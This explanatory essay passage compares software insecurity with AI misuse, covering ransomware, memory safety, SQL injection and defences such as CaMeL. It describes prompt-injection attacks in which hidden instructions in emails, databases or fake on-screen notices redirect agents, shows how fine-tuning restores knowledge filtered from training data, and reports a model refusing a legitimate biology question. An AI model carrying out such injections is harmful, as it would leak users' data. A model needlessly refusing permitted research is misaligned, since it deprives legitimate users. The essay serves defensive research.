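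NotPetya's makers wanted to do damage, so the need to make a profit did not restrain them. How much damage they did is uncertain. Clayton put the losses from both worms at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion but urged caution about such data. The chipmaker TSMC, for example, first reported a loss of $255 million and later revised it to $84 million. Wired reported in 2018 that a White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya alone at more than $10 billion. Even that is much less than the damage from a major hurricane, and the world economy kept growing, so NotPetya does not refute Odlyzko's claim.

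Recovery depended partly on luck. Wired reported that the shipping company Maersk could rebuild its network only because a power cut in Ghana had taken offline a machine holding the sole surviving copy of some essential data. Insurance did not work smoothly either. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, which refused to pay because the policy excluded acts of war. They settled in 2022.

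Ordinary ransomware weakens a different protection, the difficulty of turning a crime into money. The victim pays the criminal directly, usually in cryptocurrency, so the criminal doesn't need money mules or a buyer for stolen passwords. The harm can be far greater than the criminal's income. Clayton cited an estimate that ransomware brought in $16 million from 2015 to 2017, and expected actual losses to be several orders of magnitude higher.

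Official figures can hide this gap. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, but that figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims reported no amount. Healthcare was among the sectors hit hardest by the ten most reported types of ransomware. Even a hospital that restores its files from good backups cannot undo the harm to a patient who was treated too late.

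### The conditions for tolerable insecurity

Insecure software was tolerable when most of the following conditions held. AI-assisted fraud and routine cybercrime meet many of them, but weapons that could kill large numbers of people meet almost none.

| Condition | Fraud and routine cybercrime | Mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are small and reversible | Often for card and bank payments, rarely for cryptocurrency | No |
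| Attackers can make little profit | For many attacks, though AI may lower their costs | Of little use against someone who does not want money |
| Defenders detect attacks in time | Often after the first few victims | Only if they notice the preparations |
| Victims can recover | Usually, with refunds and backups | The dead cannot |
| Punishment deters attackers | Weakly | Not if they expect to die |
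| Insurance spreads the loss | Yes, unless one attack hits many policyholders | It can pay money but not replace lives |

Adding up expected losses hides the difference between many small thefts and one large one. Suppose thieves try to steal $100 million, either by taking $100 from each of a million people or by taking it all from one company. In the first case, a bank may notice the pattern after 10,000 thefts and block the rest. It then has to refund $1 million, which a bank with ten million customers can cover with ten cents from each. In the second case, the company loses the full $100 million at once and may go bankrupt, and nobody has a chance to learn from the first 1% of the damage.

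Insurance can make a single large loss bearable if such losses are independent. If 1,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 million in a given year, each can pay $100,000 into a shared fund, which is enough to cover one loss. If a worm hits ten of the companies in the same week, the fund owes $1 billion but has only $100 million. This is why an attack like NotPetya worries insurers more than a series of unrelated thefts with the same total cost.

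The third premise therefore applies only partly to AI misuse. A jailbreak that helps someone write scam emails adds to a problem that banks, police and insurers already handle, though not very well. One that helps someone start an epidemic is the kind of case Lampson set aside in 2004. Attacks on power grids and hospitals fall in between, because engineers can usually restore the systems but people may die in the meantime.

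### Evidence of misuse so far

Criminals already use AI for fraud. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it classed as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The average loss per complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

These numbers may be too low, because victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. But some of the scammers would have succeeded without AI. The numbers also do not show how many of them had to jailbreak a model. A model whose safeguards are working as intended may still help a fraudster write a friendly message from an investment adviser, because the request looks harmless.

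Researchers cannot count biological attacks in this way, but they can measure how much AI models help people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

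This is some evidence that knowledge from a chatbot does not quickly turn a beginner into a competent biologist. But the trial was small. With two equal groups of this size, a true doubling of the completion rate from 10% to 20% would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not. The trial also tested novices, so it does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same help. The models dated from mid-2025, and the result may not apply to the much more capable ones available in December 2026.

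### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No publicly known attacker has used a jailbroken model to kill people on a large scale, but this is limited evidence of safety. If the chance of such a catastrophe had been 20% in each of the four years since ChatGPT came out, there would still have been a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of seeing none. The earlier years also count for less, because the models of 2022 could not have helped much with a weapon. Software has a longer record, but even that is limited evidence about rare catastrophes. If the chance had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 14% chance of seeing none in the 38 years since the Morris worm.

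A better reason for reassurance is that an attacker needs far more than a jailbreak. Someone who wants to use a biological weapon has to obtain the materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent, release it effectively and avoid getting caught throughout. If there were six such steps and the attacker had a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all six would be about 1.6%. Odlyzko saw the same friction in ordinary cybercrime, where every extra step and accomplice is another opportunity for a mistake.

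By the same arithmetic, AI could matter without helping at every step. If a jailbroken model raised the chance of success from 50% to 90% on just two of the six steps, the overall chance would rise from 1.6% to about 5%. An attacker would still probably fail, but would be about three times as likely to succeed. The risk that someone succeeds would rise further if many more people tried.

Hacking involves fewer physical obstacles, so a model that can find flaws and write exploits with little supervision can carry out many of the steps itself. Jailbreaking such a model therefore takes the attacker closer to the goal. A criminal who wants money still has to get it out of the victim's account and keep it, which Herley considered the harder part. An attacker who only wants to destroy data can skip that step, as NotPetya's makers did.

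## Structural change: removing a whole class of software flaw

Mitigations made memory-safety bugs harder to exploit but did not stop programmers from introducing them. Since about 2019, some software makers have changed how they write code so that most of these bugs cannot occur. Their results are the main evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that structural change eventually shifts the balance towards defenders.

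### How a structural change differs from a mitigation

*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) traces memory-safety bugs and several other kinds of flaw to operations that are safe only under a condition the programmer has to guarantee. For example, reading the tenth item of a list is safe only if the list has at least ten items. In a large program, the code that sets the list's length may be far from the code that reads it and have a different author, so sooner or later somebody makes a mistake.

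A program may be unsafe even if the programmer remembers to include a check. In one of Kern's examples, a C program adds two non-negative numbers to get a position in a list, then checks that the sum is neither negative nor too large. On ordinary computers, a very large sum wraps round to a negative number. But the C standard does not define what happens in that case, so compilers are allowed to assume it never arises. The widely used compiler gcc therefore removes the check for a negative sum. When the sum does wrap round, the finished program reads memory outside the list.

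A structural change takes this duty away from the programmer. The language or library may offer no way to write the dangerous operation, reject code that could break the condition, or check the condition at every use and stop the program if the check fails. A mitigation, by contrast, lets the mistake take effect and obstructs what the attacker does next. In the earlier example of the twenty-character name, a program with a stack canary would let the extra characters overwrite memory and check for damage afterwards, whereas a program in a language with compulsory length checks would not write the ninth character.

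Attackers got around the earlier mitigations by finding another technique or learning a secret. A compulsory length check has no secret to leak, and it stops every overlong input, including those nobody has thought of yet. SoftBound with CETS was already a structural change by this definition, but it was too slow for wide use.

### How Rust prevents memory-safety bugs

Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, deals with overflows by checking lengths. A Rust list stores its own length, and every ordinary access first compares the requested position with that length. If the position is too high, the program stops. An attacker can still make the program crash, but cannot change the cell that records who is an administrator. Kern describes the slowdown from these checks as often negligible, partly because the compiler can leave out checks it can prove unnecessary, such as in a loop that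 runs from the first item to the last.

Use-after-free bugs need a different remedy, which in Rust is a set of rules called ownership and borrowing. Each value has one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment, a value may have either many references that only read it or a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlast the value. The compiler enforces these rules before the program runs, so they don't slow it down.

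The compiler rejects this four-line example:

```rust
let mut names = vec!["Ana"];
let first = &names[0];
names.push("Ben");
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line makes a list with one name in it. The second makes `first` a reference to that name's place in memory. The third adds another name, and if the list has no spare room, Rust has to move the list to a larger block of memory and free the old one. The last line would then read the freed memory. An equivalent C++ program compiles, and it may pass every test if the list has spare room. Rust's compiler reports an error because the third line changes the list while `first` is still borrowing from it. The programmer can fix this by printing the first name before adding the second.

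The borrowing rules are one reason Rust rejects some harmless programs. Klabnik's *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust* gives a program that creates both kinds of reference to the number 5 and then only prints it. The compiler reports an error even though nothing could go wrong.

The compiler cannot check some necessary operations, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe". *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the language's textbook, lists five things that such a block permits, including following a memory address that the compiler cannot verify. The compiler's other checks still apply inside the block. But a mistake there can cause any of the memory-safety bugs found in C, and the damage can spread to the safe code around it.

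Rust's own list type contains unsafe code, because some code has to read the item once the length check has passed. Kern argues that a reviewer can confirm that these few lines are correct without reading the programs that use them. Rust's *Unsafe Operations* advises programmers to minimise such code. Watson and colleagues note that its safety still rests on human review and informal reasoning, so Rust gives less assurance than a full proof like seL4's, but takes much less work.

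### Android's results

The best evidence that this works on a large scale comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Around 2019 its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, at first mainly Java and Kotlin and later Rust as well. They left most of the existing C and C++ in place. The figures below come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), a September 2024 update by Google, and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

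| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | The shift begins |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | Most new code is in memory-safe languages |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | Google adds about as much Rust as C++ |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% | Google adds slightly more Rust than C++ |

The number of memory-safety bugs is more informative than their share of all reports, which would also fall if people reported more flaws of other kinds. That seems to have happened until 2022, since total reports stayed at around 20 a month while memory-safety bugs became rarer. But the number of memory-safety bugs also fell by about 84% between 2019 and 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023.

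These bugs were also the most dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. Over several years they accounted for 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Google explains that a flaw in permissions usually exposes one kind of information, while a memory-safety bug can give an attacker everything the program can access.

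Vander Stoep also compared Android's Rust code with its C and C++ code. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million, and Vander Stoep describes the difference as a more than thousandfold reduction.

The difference is too large to be luck, even though the Rust rate is based on a single case. If Rust code had one such flaw per million lines, the chance of finding at most one in five million lines would be about 4%. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if two thirds of them were still undiscovered, the rate would be 0.6 per million lines, well over a thousand times lower than in C and C++.

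Unsafe blocks have caused fewer vulnerabilities than one might expect. They contain about 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines. If those lines were as prone to memory-safety vulnerabilities as C, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests this is because programmers and reviewers take extra care with these blocks, and because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

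The one potential vulnerability, CVE-2025-48530, was an overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Google fixed it before any public release. An attacker could not have exploited it on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs. Scudo puts unusable areas called guard pages around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. Not every manufacturer uses Scudo, and Google is trying to make it mandatory. The mitigation was still useful because the structural change had not prevented this overflow.

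All of this is Google's own observational data. Nobody assigned teams to Rust or C++ at random, and the counts depend partly on how hard people look for flaws. During the same years, Google also introduced Scudo, several tools for detecting memory errors and more fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs). Google acknowledges that correlation doesn't prove causation, but argues that other projects adopted these tools without seeing a similar shift. The language change is probably the main cause, since it also explains why the remaining memory-safety bugs are almost all in C and C++, but it is less certain how much of the 84% decline it caused.

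### Why changing only new code works

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, but the number of bugs fell quickly anyway because flaws are concentrated in new code. Programmers introduce flaws when they write or change code, and people gradually find and fix them, so code that nobody changes has fewer flaws over time.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox. Vulnerabilities stayed in the code for about four years on average. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution with a half-life of 1,041 days, or about 2.9 years.

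Suppose a project finds 200 flaws a year and programmers add about as many, so the total stays level. If they stop adding flaws and the half-life is three years, the number found each year will fall to 100 after three years and 50 after six. In general, the number found each year will be F × (½)^(t/h) after t years, where F is the starting number and h is the half-life in years.

Programmers rarely stop adding flaws completely. If they still add 20 a year, only the other 180 decline. After six years the project finds 20 + 180 × ¼ = 65 flaws a year. In the long run the figure settles at 20, however much old code remains.

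Google ran a similar simulation for a code base that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. Memory-safety bugs fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing. Based on its own projects, Google assumed that a bug lasts 2.5 years on average, a half-life of about 1.7 years. With that half-life and no new bugs, Android's 223 vulnerabilities in 2019 would have fallen to about 30 in 2024. The projected figure was 36, although programmers were still adding C and C++. Google thinks its work on making the old code safer may have helped.

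The calculation covers only flaws that someone eventually finds. The longest-lived flaws in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues included four in Linux that had survived for more than 13 years, and others may be older still. A better search method could therefore uncover many old flaws at once. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to do this in Linux, making flaw lifetimes rise at first and then fall, but they saw no such pattern. They also found no evidence that programmers in the 11 projects had begun introducing fewer flaws. Without a structural change, new flaws kept replacing the ones people fixed.

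### SQL injection and parameterised queries

Memory-safety bugs are not the only flaws that a redesign can prevent. Many websites keep their data in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. A hospital's website might look up a patient with this command, inserting whatever name the user typed:

```sql
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'Ana'
```

An attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, so that the command ends with `name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every patient, and the database returns every record. In this attack, called SQL injection, the attacker's data becomes part of the program's instructions, as it does in some memory-safety bugs.

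The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `name = ?`, and then sends the name separately. The database has already parsed the command when it inserts the name, so it treats any SQL in the name as part of the name of the patient to look for. This is possible because SQL, unlike the ordinary language of a prompt, has a strict grammar that separates commands from values.

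The popular database MySQL has supported this since 2004, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *FBI, H-ISAC TLP Clear Secure by Design Alert* (2024). Yet programmers still write vulnerable code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in its *Secure by Design Alert* that others had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through the file-transfer product MOVEit. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people.

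SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. But it is not among the ten weaknesses that attackers are most often known to exploit, according to a companion analysis (MITRE, 2025).

SQL injection persists partly because parameterised queries are optional. Programmers can still build commands by joining pieces of text, and these work in testing as long as nobody types anything malicious. Parameters are also limited. As alivedise points out in *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements*, they can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns. If users can choose which column to sort by, the program has to put the column's name directly into the command, and the programmer must remember to check it against an approved list. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists more than 28,000 recorded SQL injection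 vulnerabilities, including one in the sorting options of a product called ProcessMaker.

Google made the safe method compulsory for its own programmers. Its database libraries accept a query only if it has a special type, which programmers can create from text they wrote themselves but not from a user's input. If they join the two, the compiler rejects the program. Kern reports that this approach has nearly eliminated SQL injection at Google, along with cross-site scripting, a similar flaw in web pages. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes drastic reductions in common flaws across hundreds of applications and thousands of developers. Google told the US standards agency NIST that upkeep takes about a dozen full-time security engineers. These are again the company's own figures, but the contrast is large with the rest of the industry, where many programmers ignored the optional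 safe method that MySQL gave them.

### Why the change took decades

Memory-safe languages are much older than Android. Lisp dates from the late 1950s and Java from 1995. Most of these languages free memory by garbage collection, in which the running program periodically searches for data it no longer needs. This takes time and memory, and it can interrupt the program at a bad time. These drawbacks are usually acceptable in business software but often not in an operating system's kernel. Watson and colleagues write that developers of fast, low-level software had no memory-safe language available until Rust became practical over the past decade. Rust avoids garbage collection because its ownership rules determine, before the program runs, when each piece of memory will be freed.

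By then the world had billions of lines of C and C++. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. The software that runs Java and Python programs is often written in C or C++, so those programs can also depend on unsafe code. New Rust code also has to work with the old code around it, which is why Google has paid for tools that connect the two.

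The weak commercial incentives that held back stronger mitigations also delayed this change. Watson and colleagues compare the security industry to the companies that sold add-on kits for badly designed cars before safety regulation. Customers who want memory safety have trouble asking for it because there is no agreed way to specify it in a contract. Watson and colleagues therefore propose standards with several levels of assurance, which a manufacturer could meet with Rust or by other means, such as CHERI. CHERI is a processor design that enforces memory safety for C and C++ programs with few changes to their code, but it requires new chips.

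Rust may also benefit developers in ways unrelated to security, unlike most mitigations, which made programs slower and offered developers no such benefit. Vander Stoep reports that Google's Android developers had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as comparable changes in C++, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. The comparison is reasonably fair because the changes were similar in size and made by overlapping groups of developers, although they may have used Rust for different kinds of work.

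In 2025 Watson and colleagues sketched a timeline in which nearly all new security-critical systems would be memory-safe by 2037 and nearly all other new systems by 2047. Progress in AI could make this timeline too pessimistic. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) describes TRACTOR, a US military research programme that is developing AI tools to translate C into Rust automatically. Watson and colleagues thought it unclear whether such tools would ever work well enough, and warned that waiting for them could delay the move to memory-safe code by decades. They also worried that AI would write new unsafe code faster than anyone could secure it. AI models have become far better at programming since then, so the estimate of $1,000 a line is probably out of date.

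### What structural change leaves behind

The fourth premise is true of particular kinds of flaw, but not of computer security as a whole. Rust ensures that safe code uses memory correctly, but it doesn't check whether the program does what its owner intended. Suppose a customer opens an invoice at a web address ending in 1001 and changes the number to 1002. If the programmer forgot to check whose invoice that is, even a program written entirely in Rust will display another customer's invoice. To prevent this kind of logic error, someone has to specify who is allowed to see what.

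MITRE ranked missing permission checks of this kind fourth in 2025, up from ninth a year earlier. Three types of memory-safety bug are still in the top eight. The ranking is relative, so missing checks may have risen partly because other flaws became less common. Google says the flaws it finds in Android's Java code are largely logic errors and generally less severe than memory-safety bugs.

Other attacks need no software flaw. Someone who logs in with a stolen password looks like the legitimate user, and the program works as designed. Also requiring a physical security key can prevent many such logins, but that changes how people prove their identity, which no programming language does. Deception is even harder to prevent by design, because fraud victims often send the money themselves.

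## Whether AI safeguards have an equivalent structural change

Memory-safe languages made one class of software flaw rare by design. Four redesigns might do something similar for AI: separating instructions from data, leaving dangerous knowledge out of training, giving dangerous capabilities only to verified users, and proving that a system stays within formal limits. Separating instructions from data can already make some prompt injections impossible. None of the four yet does the same for jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, though several make them harder to carry out.

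### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because the database handles the command and the user's input separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argued that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. A language model receives the developer's instructions and any untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. It predicts the next token from that sequence, and nothing inside the model separates commands from data.

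Developers can train a model to give priority to the right instructions, or mark untrusted text. These methods make attacks fail more often, but they don't fix the underlying problem. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", an old name for a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit the damage an attack can do and to avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. One simple rule is to give a model reading someone's text no more privileges than that person has. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could do no more to the inbox than the stranger could.

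David C also writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, which seems inconsistent with its second place in MITRE's 2025 ranking. Even if SQL injection is still common, parameterised queries prevent it wherever programmers use them, whereas nobody has found a way to make a language model ignore every instruction in the text it processes.

### CaMeL and related designs

The NCSC post recommends designs that accept that the model is confusable and put the restrictions in ordinary software around it. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

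1. A privileged model reads the user's request but never sees the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. A conventional program runs these steps and records where each value came from. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
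4. Before the reminder goes out, the program checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be a known contact. If the check fails, the program can ask the user for approval.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The program written in the first step does not forward anything, and nothing in the email can add commands to it, even if the email completely deceives the quarantined model. The attacker may still get the quarantined model to return a different address, so the last two steps are necessary. Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models lacked those steps, and the CaMeL paper pointed out the gap.

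CaMeL is therefore a structural change for one harm, which is untrusted text adding actions to the user's task. Researchers call this protection control-flow integrity, after the software defence of the same name, and like that defence it leaves data-only attacks possible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Hidden text in the calendar can change what the email says but not who receives it.

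Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the strictest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, a separate model reads each document and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious document can at worst be misfiled. The researchers think that agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees if they can do arbitrary tasks.

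### The cost in usefulness

Several groups have used AgentDojo to measure the downsides of these restrictions. In this benchmark, an AI agent does tasks such as banking and office work while attackers hide instructions in the material it reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns on the banking tasks, with and without CaMeL's policies, alongside a new agent called Randori. *Kairos* (2026) describes a defence that lets the agent work normally but checks the effects of its actions before they reach the outside world.

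| Defence | Source of the results | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| CaMeL without policies | *The LLMbda Calculus* | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| CaMeL with policies | *The LLMbda Calculus* | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Randori | *The LLMbda Calculus* | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Kairos | *Kairos* | 2.7% | 85% |

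The three sources used different set-ups, so only the banking results are directly comparable. In the banking tests, turning on CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in the completed runs but almost halved the number of tasks the agent could do. Some ordinary requests conflict with a strict policy. If a user asks an agent to read a bill and pay it, untrusted text has to determine where the money goes. Randori lets the planning model decide to rely on a particular piece of text, provided it decides before reading anything untrusted. Both successful attacks exploited this on the same task, in which the agent had to make the payment described in a file that the attacker had replaced. A rule about where data came from cannot distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same place. Kairos barely reduced the agent's usefulness but let some attacks through, so it is closer to a mitigation than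 a structural change.

The loss of performance may shrink as models improve. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a similar design, FIDES, that stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies, and came closer to a human's performance with a stronger reasoning model. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen still lose much of their performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The best models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but could draw a fake cookie notice in an advertisement to steer the agent down a branch that led to a malicious site.

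The guarantee can also disappear when developers combine several agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator pasted a summary of the data into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

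### When the user is the attacker

None of this does much against jailbreaks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026), an extension of CaMeL, states that both systems trust the user's prompt. If a user asks for ransomware, the request reaches the privileged model as a legitimate instruction, and there is no untrusted text to isolate. The answer itself is also harmful. A policy might prevent the agent from running the ransomware, but the user can copy the code and run it elsewhere. The only defences are still refusal training, classifiers and the other existing safeguards.

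Some designs do restrain users, by narrowing what the system will do for anyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a car dealer's chatbot that a customer tries to talk into a large discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply, so the customer's arguments cannot influence the price. This design works only because the chatbot has one purpose, as with the bank's assistant and its 200 approved replies.

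### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A jailbreak can only unlock capabilities the model already has. If developers remove dangerous material from the training data, an attacker who gets past every refusal may still get nothing useful. Filtering the data looks more like a structural change than adding a classifier does, because it doesn't depend on a barrier that the attacker could get around.

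*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested the idea on language models that anyone could download. The team filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models further on new examples (fine-tuning). The University of Oxford (2025), which took part, reported that a filtered model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens, drawn from up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and bioweapons, making it over ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods.

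In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat ten thousand steps as the upper limit of what an attacker needs to restore the lost performance. They estimate that such a run would take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost about $50, at $5 an hour. The attacker would also need the papers and enough skill to fine-tune a model.

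Their own study, which included researchers from AISI, looked at protein language models. These learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, up to three billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering mainly limited improvement on viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

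The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Restoring the largest model's lost performance took $47 to $79 of computing. At the same prices, restoring the next largest, with 650 million parameters, cost about $15, so the cost rose roughly in proportion to the size of the model. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, although two sizes are a weak basis for a forecast. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But a few thousand dollars would not stop a well-funded group, which would have to pay only once and could then share the restored model.

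AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model openly, which these results do not support if filtering is the only safeguard. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple methods can sometimes extract dangerous signals from a filtered model without fine-tuning it. Few developers in this field use any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found them on 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models.

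More encouragingly, models that had not seen a family of viruses did not generalise to its proteins from those of other families. If governments or databases restricted access to the most dangerous sequences, attackers would find it harder to restore what a filter had removed. Such restrictions would help mainly with data that is not yet public. The study measured general skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how much that skill contributes to making a weapon.

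Filtering gives better protection when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because outsiders cannot fine-tune it without permission. An attacker can still put the missing information into the prompt or have the model search for it online. A capable model might also work out some of it from the science that remains in its training data. Filtering affects every user, so a vaccine researcher loses the same abilities as an attacker. It is particularly unsuitable for preventing hacking, because a model that understands code well enough to repair security flaws has most of the knowledge it needs to find and exploit them.

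### Restricting capabilities to verified users

Developers can limit a capability to users they have checked instead of removing it for everyone. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos to approved organisations, and OpenAI has a trusted-access scheme for people who do defensive security work. As long as the login system works, such a scheme can guarantee that people without an approved account cannot send a prompt to the restricted version.

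That guarantee covers less than it seems to, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 therefore gains at least part of what Mythos users have. The access rule lets fewer people use the model freely, but the public version still depends on classifiers and refusals.

Training two different models would remove this weakness. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small set of a model's parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in the version for trusted users. A jailbreak of the public version would expose much less dangerous knowledge, and vaccine researchers could apply for the full version. Researchers have tried this on language models with up to five billion parameters, which are probably far smaller than the leading models.

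Attackers can also use verified accounts. Suppose 10,000 people have access, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year that someone steals or borrows their account. The developer should expect about ten such cases a year, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. With 500 users, there is still a 39% chance of at least one. Physical security keys make theft much harder, but they do not help if the verified person is the attacker. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, though a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the anthrax's source. A scientist in that position would pass any reasonable identity check, so the developer would have to detect the misuse by monitoring the account.

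Legitimate users bear much of the burden. Students, independent researchers and people at small institutions may find it hard to prove that they need access, and without it they have to use the restricted version. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a question about a method that breaks open human cells in patient samples to make microbial DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and the colleague who had written the question gave one of the answers, which cost five cents, a score of 85%. This is a single question, but it shows how a restriction can inconvenience a legitimate researcher without keeping the information from anyone else.

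The same problem limits how long a restriction can last. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. If the gap stays this short, a company that limits a hacking capability to verified users keeps it from everyone else for less than a year. Defenders could use that time to find and patch flaws. Attackers may also be able to rebuild a restricted tool themselves. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology models from limited public information, and warns that this could undermine safeguards that depend on keeping such models closed.

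### Proposals for formal guarantees

The most ambitious proposals would extend to AI the kind of proof that protects the seL4 kernel. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. Either guarantee depends on the world model being accurate.

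Researchers can already do something like this for some properties. Nikolaou and colleagues translate an agent's plan into a simplified model with a finite number of states, and a conventional checker goes through every possible path before the agent acts. The checker can confirm, for example, that the agent will never disconnect a company's computer from the network without approval. If it finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path so the agent can correct the plan.

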